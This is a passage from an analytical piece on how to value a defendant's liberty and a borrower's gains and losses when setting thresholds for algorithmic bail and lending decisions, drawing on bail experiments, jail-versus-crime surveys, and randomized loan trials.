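The choices clearly changed. Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last row because they think this metric best fits a comparison of average utility, and they report a highly significant increase (a z-score of 3.28). But the z-score calculated from the counts is only about 1.7, below the usual standard of 1.96.

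The last column suggests a more serious problem. Three of the six combinations of utility table and comparison group led to the metric in the third row, so people choosing at random would have ended up with it half the time. Kandul and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompted group's choices and random picks. The prompt may have made people think about utility, or the menu may have produced most of the shift by itself. The prompt also had no significant effect on how fair people thought the agency's decisions were.

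Kandul and colleagues warn that someone could use such prompts to push people toward a preferred answer. A partial remedy is to vary the menus, orders and wordings across respondents and distrust any value that changes with them. For bail and lending, the experiment is a reason to ask officials about the subject's utility before they choose a metric. It does not provide values for that utility, because the participants were outside observers and their tables allowed only 0 and 1. Such a table could not represent a default that leaves a borrower worse off than a refusal.

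### Money, experience and overconfidence

Willingness to pay understates harm to poor people, because they have less to pay with. Suppose someone who earns $15,000 a year would pay $200 to avoid a week in jail, and someone who earns $150,000 would pay $2,000. These answers imply that jail is ten times as bad for the richer person. If answers in dollars rise with income but answers in units of time do not, the rise probably reflects ability to pay.

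Economists sometimes correct for this with income weights. If a dollar is worth less to people in proportion to how much they earn, they can multiply each answer by a reference income, say $60,000, and divide it by the person's own income. Both answers then become $800. But this assumes that the value of a dollar falls at a particular rate as income rises. If it falls faster, so that each weight is raised to the power of 1.5, the poorer person's week counts for $1,600 and the richer person's for about $500. Questions about time avoid this problem, though a month at home under supervision is harder on someone who works night shifts or has no stable home.

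People also misjudge things they have not experienced, and they may get used to bad experiences. Comparing people with and without the experience can reveal this. *Predicting Offender-Generated Exchange Rates* surveyed 588 people serving community sentences and found that those who had been in prison would serve less of an alternative sentence to avoid returning. They may have found prison less bad than they had feared, or adapted to it. People who mind prison less may also be more likely to end up there.

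Some answers do not fit the method. Williams, May and Wood report in *The Lesser of Two Evils?* that many offenders would rather go to prison than serve any amount of a community sanction. These offenders have no exchange rate, so an analyst who reports an average has either left them out or invented a number for them.

It helps to ask both people who have experienced an outcome and people who haven't, but whose answers to use depends on whether wellbeing means how life feels or, as Sen proposed, what a person is able to do and be.

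Borrowers have a different problem, because the value of a loan depends on a probability they may misjudge. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 customers at six branches of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering their pawned item at 92 percent, but 44 percent of loans on the usual terms ended in default.

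The borrower in the earlier example gains 10 cents per dollar by repaying and loses 90 cents by defaulting. With a 92 percent chance of repaying, the borrower gains an average of 2 cents per dollar, but with a 56 percent chance, the borrower loses an average of 34 cents.

Watching what borrowers choose does not solve this. DiTraglia and colleagues offered some customers a choice between the usual loan and one with monthly payments and a small late fee. Only 11 percent chose monthly payments, although being assigned to them cut the average borrower's financial costs by 19 percent. Those who would have turned the plan down also saved money when assigned to it. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not establish it, and their survey measure of it did not predict who chose the plan.

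The problem also varies by type of loan. DiTraglia and colleagues cite a study in which payday borrowers in the United States underestimated their future borrowing by only 4 percentage points. The remedy is to ask borrowers only how good repayment would be for them and how bad default would be, and to take the probability of default from repayment records. Even then, someone who does not expect to default may not have thought much about what it would be like.

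### Exaggeration and accuracy auctions

If a court releases the defendants who say they would suffer most in jail, every defendant has a reason to exaggerate. One sign of exaggeration is answers bunching at the top of the scale. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, consider a system that collects people's reports of how much a correct prediction is worth to them and prioritizes accuracy for those who report high values. They show that if answering is free, everyone should report the maximum, so the answers give the system no information.

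Their solution is an auction. People in the training data submit bids, and the model weights a mistake about each person in proportion to that person's bid. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the smallest bid that would have secured it, which is often zero because the model would have been right even without a bid.

Suppose a correct prediction is worth $60 to a woman, and the model predicts correctly for her if she bids at least $25. She pays $25 whether she bids $60 or $200, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If she bids $20, she misses a prediction that was worth $35 more to her than its price. If the required bid were $80, she could win only by paying $80 for something worth $60 to her. So her best bid is always the true value.

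Sadi and colleagues prove that, for many common linear models, the expected total of these payments stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. In their tests on American census records, at most 20 people paid. People the model later scores pay nothing. For models that predict from the most similar past cases, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

In these tests, the researchers assigned values to the records instead of having real people bid, in one case basing the values on the hours a person worked. Training the model on those values raised the total benefit by up to 5 percent. When they based the values on the outcome being predicted, the benefit rose by up to 23 percent, but accuracy fell by up to 21 percent.

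The method suits services such as career advice, where people want the prediction to be right. Its proofs assume that everyone prefers a correct prediction to a wrong one. That is false of a defendant who would commit a crime if released. A loan applicant who would default might also gain from a wrong prediction, if defaulting is better for them than being refused.

Sadi and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may not be able to afford a bid that matches their true value. Cash bail already has this problem. The auction guarantees that nobody who bids honestly ends up worse off than if they had stayed out of it. This guarantee does little for a defendant, who can't stay out of the court's decision, or for a borrower with no other lender.

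A simpler remedy is to separate the survey from the decision. A court can survey former defendants, whose cases are over, and use their answers to set values for future cases. They may still exaggerate out of sympathy, but they can't avoid jail by giving a high number. However, the court gets only an average for people in similar circumstances, so it may miss a defendant whose loss is unusually large.

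### From many answers to one number

Averages can hide disagreement. In the transplant survey, patients disadvantaged by a less compatible blood type or immune system got an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because no weight can be negative, a spread that large means a few people cared a great deal about this group and most cared little.

People sometimes disagree along racial or political lines. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Some participants rated algorithms that favor historically marginalized groups. For bail decisions, members of racial minorities rated such an algorithm as highly as one that ignores group membership, while members of the dominant racial group rated it as poorly as one that favors privileged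 groups. Liberals and conservatives split in a similar way over hiring. An average rating would reflect neither side's view.

An analyst can report the spread of answers and work out the decisions under each group's values. Where the groups would make the same decision about a defendant, their disagreement about values does not affect that case. Where they would decide differently, deliberation may bring them closer, but averaging their answers gives more influence to whichever group is larger in the sample.

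Even honest and stable answers do not provide a common unit for comparing people's utilities. Two defendants may both place a month in jail at 0.9 in the standard gamble, even if one suffers twice as much as the other from both the month and the year. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such a comparison. In his view, claims that one person gains more satisfaction than another rest on value judgments, not on economic science.

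John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in the 1950s that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He thought that the same basic psychological laws apply to everyone, so if two people have similar backgrounds and react in similar ways, it would be arbitrary to assume that one feels far more than the other. He also proved that if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, although the theorem does not determine the weights.

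Harsanyi's reply seems good enough for everyday comparisons, such as judging that a month in jail is worse for a parent who would lose custody of a child than for someone with no such tie. It is weaker when people's lives differ a lot, or when a judge who has never been in jail has to imagine the defendant's position. An analyst can pick two outcomes, assume that the difference between them matters equally to everyone, and check how much depends on that assumption. In the earlier table based on Yang's figures, the detention threshold was 22 percent with the defendant's loss halved and 85 percent with it doubled. A defendant with a 10 percent risk is released either way, but the decision for one with a 50 percent risk depends on a comparison between people that no survey can settle.

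## Put a value on a defendant's liberty

Estimates of what a day in jail costs a defendant run from about $11 to more than $20,000. The low figure is based on what defendants pay for release, and the high one on a survey in which people compared jail with being the victim of a crime. A court using the low figure would detain people it would release under the high one.

### What defendants pay to get out

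Cash bail puts a price on release. Suppose a defendant expects her case to take 90 days and can go home if she pays a bail bondsman a nonrefundable fee of $1,000. If she pays, 90 days of freedom are worth at least $1,000 to her, and if she has the money but stays in jail, they are worth less. One defendant's choice gives only an upper or lower limit on that value. But if courts offer similar defendants different prices, researchers can see how the share who pay falls as the price rises, and estimate the most a typical defendant would pay.

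*Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) estimates that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $11 a day. The estimate uses data from the Philadelphia bail experiment, which randomly assigned defendants to groups with different recommended bail amounts. Ordinary court records are less suitable because judges set higher bail for some defendants for reasons that may also affect how much those defendants want to get out. Abrams and Rohlfs then weighed lost freedom and jail costs against flight and new crimes. The best bail amounts were close to the ones judges had been setting, although they call these estimates imprecise. A higher value for freedom would have favored lower bail.

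But defendants can pay only with money they have or can borrow. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, report that among people detained in Philadelphia and Miami between 2006 and 2014, only 32 percent had a formal job in the year before their arrest. Average formal earnings were $4,524 a year, or about $1,100 for 90 days. The bail experiment took place earlier, so the comparison is loose, but the $1,000 may reflect what defendants had more than what they would lose. In New York City in 2013, an estimated 30 percent of felony defendants and 46 percent of other defendants stayed in jail on bail of $500 or less. If we treated this as a free choice, it would imply that they valued freedom until trial at less than $500.

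Vojta (2024), in *U.S. v. Kordel, Parallel Proceedings, and the Value of Statistical Freedom*, suggests measuring the same thing among richer people. The "value of statistical freedom" is what a person would pay to stay out of prison. It is named after the value of statistical life, which economists infer from the money people accept for small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

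Vojta proposes studying people whom a regulator is suing and who may also face criminal charges for the same conduct. These people must decide whether to answer the regulator's questions. Prosecutors can use the answers later, as they did against two executives in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Kordel* (1970). Silence protects the defendants in the criminal case, but the civil court may hold it against them. Anyone who stays silent therefore accepts a larger expected loss of money in return for less expected time in prison. If silence adds $60,000 to the expected civil loss and removes three months of expected prison time, a person who chooses it values freedom at at least $20,000 a month, or about $670 a day.

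Vojta offers the method but no estimate, and warns that such cases are few and that wealthy defendants may push the figure too high. A conviction can also end a career, so these defendants would be paying for more than time out of prison. Still, the method would show how much of the $11 reflects poverty.

### Liberty's share of the bill

Yang used the bail estimate in a partial accounting of what it costs to detain a borderline defendant.

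| Effect of detention | How Yang values it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost freedom | 14.4 more days in custody, at $11 to $140 a day | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost earnings | $948 a year over a working life | $18,960 |
| Lost benefits | $502 a year in unemployment insurance and tax credits | $10,041 |
| Cost of jail | 14.4 days at $20 a day | $288 |
| Fewer missed court dates | 15.6 percentage points, at $1,185 each | −$185 |
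| Change in crime, before and after trial | Change in arrests for eight offenses, at the social cost of each | $26,123 to $70,104 |
| Total | | $55,385 to $101,223 |

The $140 a day comes from laws that compensate people for wrongful convictions. For earnings and benefits, Yang assumes the yearly loss continues over the person's working life and discounts it at 3 percent a year to age 34, the average age in the sample.

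Liberty makes up between 0.3 and 2 percent of the total. Dobbie and Yang cite a version of the calculation that leaves liberty out, and the result is almost the same, at $55,143 to $99,124.

The $158 bail estimate is hard to reconcile with the $18,960 in lost earnings on the line below it. If two weeks in jail cost a defendant that much, one who knew this and could raise the money should pay far more than $158 to avoid them. Either defendants can't pay or they don't foresee the loss, and in both cases the bail estimate is too low.

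Measuring harm mainly by earnings also makes jailing people without work look less harmful. If a new arrest has a social cost of $44,700, as before, detaining a defendant who would have had no formal earnings or benefits breaks even at a 1 percent risk if a day of liberty is worth $11, and at a 5 percent risk if it is worth $140. For a defendant with the average loss of earnings, the thresholds are 43 and 48 percent. Because people with jobs lose more earnings in detention, a court that followed these figures would tend to jail the unemployed first.

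The crime line is the largest and the least reliable. In Yang's estimates, detention reduces arrests for robbery, assault, burglary, theft, rape and drunk driving, but increases arrests for drug offenses and murder. Murder arrests rise by nine per 1,000 detained defendants. At a social cost of $4.3 million to $11.6 million per murder, that adds $38,700 to $104,000 per defendant, more than the whole crime line. Without the murder estimate, detention would reduce the cost of crime by about $10,400 to $33,900, and the total would range from a net cost of about $18,800 to a net benefit of about $2,800.

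Murder is so rare that a few cases can move an estimate like this, and borderline defendants are more likely than others to face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. Yang warns that many of the estimates are imprecise. (The rows at the lower crime costs also add up to about $28,300, not $26,123.) Dropping murder isn't neutral either, because it is the crime people most want to prevent. We probably can't tell from this table whether detention raises or lowers the total cost of crime. Yang suggests using the totals as a break-even test, in which unmeasured benefits such as deterrence would have to be worth at least $55,385 to justify detaining the borderline defendant. Given the doubt about murder, that threshold could be much lower.

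### What detention does to work and later arrests

The evidence behind the table comes from courts that assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random. Some judges are stricter than others. Defendants who get a strict judge are otherwise similar to those who get a lenient one, so later differences between the two groups show the effects of detention. Dobbie and Yang review several studies of this kind. The main one, by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, follows more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami.

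| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| In formal work three to four years later | −9.4 |
| Missed a court date | −15.6 |
| Arrested again before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Arrested again after the case ended | +12.1 |

Most of the extra convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant who has spent weeks in jail can often plead guilty, be sentenced to time served, and go home that day. The conviction then makes it harder to find a job, which may be why arrests rise later. A court that looked only at the period before trial would see the 18.9-point drop in arrests and miss most of the offsetting increase. Researchers found a similar pattern in New York City felony cases. In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, others found that setting cash bail raised new crime by 0.7 percentage points a year and had a negligible effect on court attendance.

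These results apply to defendants on whom judges disagree, who made up only about 13 percent of the Philadelphia and Miami sample. They don't show what would happen if courts released the people whom nearly every judge detains.

The studies also differ on whether detention leads to more time behind bars after trial. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found a small, statistically insignificant effect on incarceration after trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Distortion of Justice*, found that detention lengthens incarceration sentences by 42 percent and raises the court fees defendants owe by 41 percent. If Stevenson's result holds in other courts, the 14.4 days in Yang's table may be too few.

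Later work has mostly widened the list of harms. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang (2022) estimated that a person who spends just three days in jail loses $29,000 on average. This matches the sum of the earnings and benefits lines in Yang's table, so about a third of it is money that taxpayers keep. They also found that where a county's detention rate rose by 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2009, its poverty rate rose by about 1.4 points. This is only an association, which other changes in those counties could partly explain.

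Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, goes further, arguing that jail makes both court attendance and crime worse from the first day. This conflicts with the 15.6-point drop in missed court dates, though the length of the stay may explain part of the difference. A defendant held until the case ends can't miss court, but one who goes home after three days can, and may have lost a job or a place in a shelter in the meantime. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, which looks at Bernalillo County, New Mexico, cautions that most research in this area examines only the costs of detention.

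### Comparing jail with crime directly

Stevenson and Mayson used a method called relative harm valuation, in which people choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime, without putting a price on either. Stevenson described it in the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. In an online survey, respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail, then what would be hard about being the victim of a crime. Next they made a series of choices, such as between a month in jail and a burglary. Those who chose the month then chose between a year in jail and the burglary. Finally, they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They answered the same questions for robbery and serious assault.

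The questions are about the respondents themselves because Stevenson thought that if people were asked about sending "George" to jail to spare "Maria" a burglary, they would assume George had done something wrong and care less about him. Their answers would then reflect the discount that Stevenson and Mayson reject.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The medians were very similar across race, gender and social class. Almost nobody would spend more than a year in jail to avoid a burglary.

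According to their article in The Appeal, nearly a third of the sample said that they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third said that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall medians. This is reassuring, but the first group includes people who were never incarcerated themselves, so the result doesn't isolate those who were. As noted earlier, probationers who had been in prison were less willing than others to accept an alternative to avoid going back.

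Two other legal scholars, Bambauer and Roth (2021), independently developed the same kind of survey to study when a prison sentence is out of proportion to the harm of the crime. They asked how long people would stay in prison to avoid being a victim. Their initial results suggest that some crimes routinely lead to sentences grossly disproportionate to the harm. *Choosing Freedom*, an essay in Inquest by all four researchers, reports one clear difference between the surveys. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack rather than go to prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gap. The surveys agree on how much people dread incarceration, so the wording of one questionnaire is less likely to have produced that result, although both rely on imagined experiences.

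### How dangerous a defendant would have to be

The medians give a detention threshold without converting harms to dollars. If each day in jail is equally harmful, the threshold is the length of the detention divided by the number of days in jail that are as bad as the crime. At the median of 30 days for a serious assault, a three-day detention to prevent one requires a risk above 3/30, or 10 percent. This risk is the chance that the defendant would commit the assault during those three days, because the detention can prevent only crimes in that period.

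| Length of detention | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | Never | 100% | 10% |
| 14 days | Never | Never | 47% |
| 30 days | Never | Never | 100% |

"Never" means that preventing one such crime could not justify the detention even if the court were certain the defendant would otherwise commit it. To be justified, a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries, 10 robberies or one serious assault.

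Courts cannot predict nearly that well. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS by Thomas Blomberg and colleagues (2010), in which defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of arrest for a violent offense within a month. At that rate, a court would have to detain 40 of these people for a month each to prevent one violent offense. By the median answers, those 40 months in jail do as much harm as 40 serious assaults. Detaining the group breaks even only if a serious assault is as bad as 40 months in jail, or if the court counts a defendant's suffering at one-fortieth of a victim's.

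Jailing all the New Jersey defendants with a violence flag made sense only if a violent offense was at least five or six times as bad as a detention. By the survey's median answers, a serious assault is five or six times as bad as a detention of five or six days, but criminal cases usually take far longer.

### Why the dollar figures and the survey disagree

Dividing the social cost of each crime in Yang's table by the number of days in jail that survey respondents considered equally bad gives a dollar value for a day in jail. A burglary costs society $21,617 to $50,291, and respondents considered it as bad as one day in jail, so that day is also valued at $21,617 to $50,291.

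| Basis of the estimate | Implied value of a day in jail |
| --- | --- |
| Bail choices | $11 |
| Compensation for wrongful conviction | $140 |
| Survey, using serious assault | $1,400 to $3,700 |
| Survey, using burglary | $21,600 to $50,300 |
| Survey, using robbery | $24,400 to $111,200 |

The gap exists partly because the social cost of a burglary can include harm to the community, while the survey covers only the victim's own experience. But even if the victim bore only a tenth of that cost, avoiding a day in jail would still be worth about $2,200, nearly 200 times the bail figure.

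Stevenson explains in the University of Virginia School of Law interview that many estimates of the cost of crime come from asking people what they would pay to lower the crime rate in their area. A cost-benefit analysis that also uses the $11 therefore values crime by what the general public would pay to avoid it, and jail by what poor defendants can pay. The harm to the defendant would count for less even if jail and burglary were equally bad for everyone. The survey removes this distortion because each respondent weighs both harms on the same scale.

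The two approaches rank the crimes differently. In Yang's table, a robbery costs about two to three times as much as an assault. In the survey, an assault is as bad as ten robberies, assuming a month in jail is ten times as bad as three days. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since the survey specified a serious assault and Yang's category may include milder ones. The assumption about jail time is also doubtful. A month is less than ten times as bad if the first days are the worst, but it may be more if a defendant would keep a job after three days away and lose it after a month. So one can't derive a single value for a day in jail from the survey.

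The value placed on liberty can decide whether a court should detain a defendant. If each violent offense is counted as an assault at Yang's lower figure of $41,046, jailing a defendant in the highest COMPAS group for a month prevents an average of $1,026 of harm. With liberty valued at $11 a day and the jail bed at $20 a day, the month costs $930, so the court should detain. With liberty valued at $140 a day, the month costs $4,800, so the court should release. If the defendant also loses the average amount of earnings from detention, release is better at either value.

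### How wrong the survey could be

People who answer a hypothetical question may misjudge what jail is like. The order of the questions may also have influenced their answers. Starting with a month in jail, if it had any effect, probably pulled answers toward longer stays and made jail look less harmful than respondents felt it to be. Inquest also raises the question of whose answers should count. A typical respondent may have more to lose than a defendant with no job or home, or may be better able to recover.

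The 2.5 percent figure measures arrests rather than crimes. If only one violent crime in four leads to an arrest, the real risk is 10 percent and the court prevents one crime for every ten detentions. On the other hand, police sometimes arrest the wrong person, and a "violent offense" can be much less harmful than a serious assault.

Crime also frightens people who are not its victims, and the survey leaves this out. Stevenson and Mayson reply that detention has indirect harms too, including fear in the community and expense to the state, and that they do not expect these to change the main result. That seems reasonable for a general comparison, but less convincing for a neighborhood where one man's release would keep many people indoors.

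None of these errors would close a forty-to-one gap by itself, but their effects multiply. Suppose one violent crime in four leads to an arrest, community fear doubles the net harm of each crime, and the survey overstates the harm of jail threefold. The ratio then falls from 40:1 to about 1.7:1. Detention would still do more harm than it prevented, but by a much smaller margin.

The survey also leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson explain that it makes no sense to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, because most people would say a lifetime. They suggest that such crimes could be included by assuming how much worse they are than the ones in the survey. In Yang's table, a murder costs about 105 times as much as an assault. With that ratio, month-long detentions would break even at the original 40 to 1 only if more than a third of the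 violent offenses in the highest COMPAS group were murders. At 1.7 to 1, fewer than one in a hundred would have to be murders.

For a single defendant, the same ratio would justify a month in jail if the risk of murder during that month were above about 1 percent. A general score for violent arrests doesn't show whether anyone exceeds that threshold, but the facts of a case sometimes do. Stevenson and Mayson accept that a court may be able to identify someone dangerous enough from specific facts, such as that a man has threatened to kill his former partner and has just bought a gun.

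## Put a value on a loan to the borrower

A loan can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would, whereas release usually leaves a defendant better off than jail. The borrower gets money now but also a debt that may outlast whatever the money bought. An analyst therefore has to estimate the gain and the harm separately.

| Component | What to count | Where it goes in the borrower's payoff table |
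| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the money | A repaired car, a rent payment, an older debt paid off | Accept, whatever the outcome |
| Interest and fees | The price of the loan, plus late fees and the cost of renewing it | Accept, mostly when the borrower repays |
| Default | Lost collateral, calls from collectors, wages taken by court order, worse access to credit | Accept and default |
| Refusal | A lost job, a missed bill, a worse loan from someone else | Refuse, whatever the outcome would have been |

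A high interest rate does not by itself make a loan harmful. Karlan and Zinman studied a South African lender that charged about 200 percent a year on four-month loans, so a person who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470. The median loan was $127, or 40 percent of the median borrower's monthly income. Interest on it came to about $60, less than six days' income. The loan was cheap if it paid for a car repair that saved the borrower's job, but expensive if it paid for a party.

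### Approving rejected applicants at random

Lenders sometimes approve a random selection of the applicants they would normally reject, to check whether their credit scores are too strict. Researchers can then compare these borrowers with applicants who stayed rejected to measure what a loan is worth relative to a refusal, taking into account whatever rejected applicants manage to do without one.

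Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied 787 loan applicants whom loan officers had rejected but considered close to acceptable. The officers received computer-generated advice to approve 325 of them but followed it in only 53 percent of cases, so the effect of actually getting a loan is roughly twice the effects reported below. Surveyors who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the applicants' households six to twelve months later, after the loans were due.

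| Outcome | Effect of the computer's advice to approve |
| --- | --- |
| Applicant has a job | +11 percentage points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 points |
| Household income is above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Work and income, combined | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Food, combined | +0.12 standard deviations |
| Mental health, combined | −0.15 standard deviations |
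| All outcomes, combined | +0.07 standard deviations |

The effects on poverty and mental health narrowly miss statistical significance. Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people stay employed, perhaps by paying for transport.

The combined figure gives every outcome equal weight, which is a value judgment. On the combined scores for work, food and mental health alone, the loans did net harm if mental health counts more than about twice as much as each of the others. It is also unclear whose mental health suffered. Karlan and Zinman found significant harm among women but not men. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary from a research network that runs trials on poverty, reports no significant effect on women, and more stress but less depression among men. A software error skipped the mental health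 questions for almost half the sample, so a lender should not set different values for men and women on this evidence.

A trial in Nigeria found the opposite pattern, with better mental health but no clear change in income. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, in which a phone-app lender charging 15 to 22 percent a month approved a random half of applicants regardless of their credit score. About three months later, applicants with low scores who were automatically approved rated their wellbeing 0.28 standard deviations higher than similar applicants without automatic approval, mostly because they were less depressed. The trial found no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same gain in wellbeing.

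This is a surprisingly large effect for about $30 of extra borrowing. Björkegren and colleagues cite an average gain in mental health of about 0.1 standard deviations from cash transfers, which are much larger and don't have to be repaid. The analysis covers only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial, all of whom volunteered for the survey. Borrowers had also not yet repaid 46 percent of the money, so many answered before they had felt the full cost. Offering people a larger first loan made no difference to their wellbeing. Part of the benefit may be the security of knowing that one can borrow, in which case the value of an approval does not rise in proportion to the size of the loan.

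*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024; published in *The Accounting Review* in 2025) reports much larger economic gains from a similar experiment in Kenya, including 20.8 percent higher income. But the income figures come from loan applications, so they cover only people who applied again, and borrowers whose first loan went badly may not have. The comparison group also leaves out rejected applicants who had since qualified for a loan, probably the ones whose finances improved most. Chen and colleagues found similar results in data that the app collected whether or not people reapplied, but these data cover only travel and money transfers. The loans plausibly raised incomes, but probably by less than 20.8 percent.

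Other studies are less encouraging. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a Manila lender's three-month business loans and found no support for the usual claim that small loans raise profits and household spending. J-PAL reports that business owners in the approved group had 0.27 fewer paid employees on average, which suggests that the smaller businesses may have been more profitable. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found no harm to borrowers' financial wellbeing from loans made by phone, although most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees for doing so. A short course on how the loans worked increased demand for them, which raised the overall risk of default.

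A review by Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) found little evidence that phone loans consistently help borrowers, and no study that showed statistically significant harm. But averages can hide harm to particular people. Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit*, drew on 405 studies of credit for people whom ordinary banks serve poorly. They conclude that harm is concentrated among very poor people who borrow repeatedly to cover everyday spending, first-time entrepreneurs who take large loans without other support, and people with frequent emergencies and rigid repayment dates. Women who are liable for a loan but do not control how the household spends it can also bear the risk without getting the benefit.

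### From an average effect to a payoff table

These trials estimate the average effect of a loan, but a payoff table needs separate values for people who repay and people who default. With G and L again as the borrower's gain from repaying and loss from defaulting, compared with a refusal, and p as the share who repay,

average effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L.

In the South African trial, 71.5 percent of the extra borrowers repaid in full. Doubling the combined effect of 0.07 gives an average gain of about 0.14 standard deviations for people who got a loan. Many pairs of values for G and L would produce this average:

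| Assumption about default | G | L | Loan is better for the borrower above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than a refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Half as bad as repayment is good | 0.24 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Twice as bad as repayment is good | 0.97 | 1.93 | 67% |

The last row is hard to believe, because a default on a $127 loan would have to worsen the average outcome by almost two standard deviations. In any case, a positive average effect means that default was less than 2.5 times as bad as repayment was good. Hertweck and colleagues' invented values of +10, −5, −1 and 0 are well within this limit. The earlier borrower who gained 10 cents by repaying and lost 90 by defaulting falls outside it, though such a borrower may exist in other markets.

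Researchers could separate G from L by comparing groups with different repayment rates. If a loan produced an average gain of 0.25 in a group where 90 percent repay and 0.10 in a group where 60 percent repay, G would be 0.30 and L would be 0.20. A borrower would then break even at a 40 percent chance of repaying. But this method works only if both groups gain equally from repaying and lose equally from defaulting, and they may not. Björkegren and colleagues found signs that applicants with low credit scores and those without jobs gained more from approval, although these differences were generally not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of larger gains among people with no credit bureau score. If this pattern is real, some of the people who would benefit most from a loan are among those lenders are most reluctant to accept.

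L also depends on the lender's policies. The Nigerian lender charged no late fee and simply refused to lend again to anyone who defaulted. The South African lender used frequent phone calls, court summonses and deductions from wages. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, which covers phone loans in sub-Saharan Africa, found that even text messages about overdue loans may have worsened borrowers' stress and financial security, though they increased repayment. A lender that wants to reduce harm can therefore change what happens after a default as well as whom it accepts.

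The value of a refusal is equally uncertain. Hertweck and colleagues set it at −1, assuming that another bank will lend, but rejected applicants in South Africa did not fully replace the credit elsewhere, and they were more likely to be out of work and hungry. In Nigeria, people without automatic approval borrowed more from friends and family. This may be cheaper than a loan at 15 percent a month, but it can strain those relationships, and Björkegren and colleagues speculate that borrowers felt better partly because they relied less on others.

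### Loans that people repay at too high a price

The payoff tables so far give the same benefit to everyone who repays. This poorly describes payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical American payday loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, and borrowers often take out a new one as soon as they repay the last. DiTraglia and colleagues cite a default rate of only 3 percent for these loans, so most of the possible harm falls on people who do repay.

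Suppose a $100 loan saves someone a $40 late fee on the rent. If she repays after two weeks with $15 in interest, she gains $25. If she needs three more loans before she can clear the debt, she pays $60 in interest and loses $20. Both outcomes count as successes in a credit model that predicts default, because she repays in both.

Whether repeat borrowing is a trap depends partly on whether borrowers expect it. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked 1,205 customers at payday lending shops in Indiana how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks, then checked the answers against a statewide database of payday loans. On average, borrowers predicted 70 percent, and 74 percent of those who received no reward for staying out of debt borrowed again. Before publication, 103 experts had predicted, on average, that borrowers would underestimate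 their chances of borrowing again by 30 percentage points. But the least experienced quarter of borrowers did underestimate them by 20 points, so a lender should not rely on a new customer's decision to borrow as evidence that the loan is good for them.

Experienced borrowers may know that they will borrow again and still wish they wouldn't. To test this, Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they valued a promise of $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose the promise would lower a woman's chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. She would then have a 50 percent chance of collecting the $100, which is worth $50 on average. But in 20 percent of cases, she would go without a loan she would otherwise have taken. If going without costs her between $0 and $100, and $50 on average, this lowers the value of the promise by $10, to $40. If she values the promise at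 more than $40, she must see some benefit in keeping her future self from borrowing.

On average, borrowers valued the promise about 30 percent more than this kind of calculation implies, even though they disliked risk, which should have made them value it less. Allcott and colleagues built a model of borrowing from these answers and used it to compare regulations. In the published version, they conclude that banning payday loans would make borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing might make them better off. The model measures borrowers' welfare by their long-run preferences, and the only errors it includes are a bias toward the present and mistaken predictions about that bias. A borrower who misunderstands the fees, for instance, could benefit more from a ban than the model suggests.

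### Lenders that earn more from default

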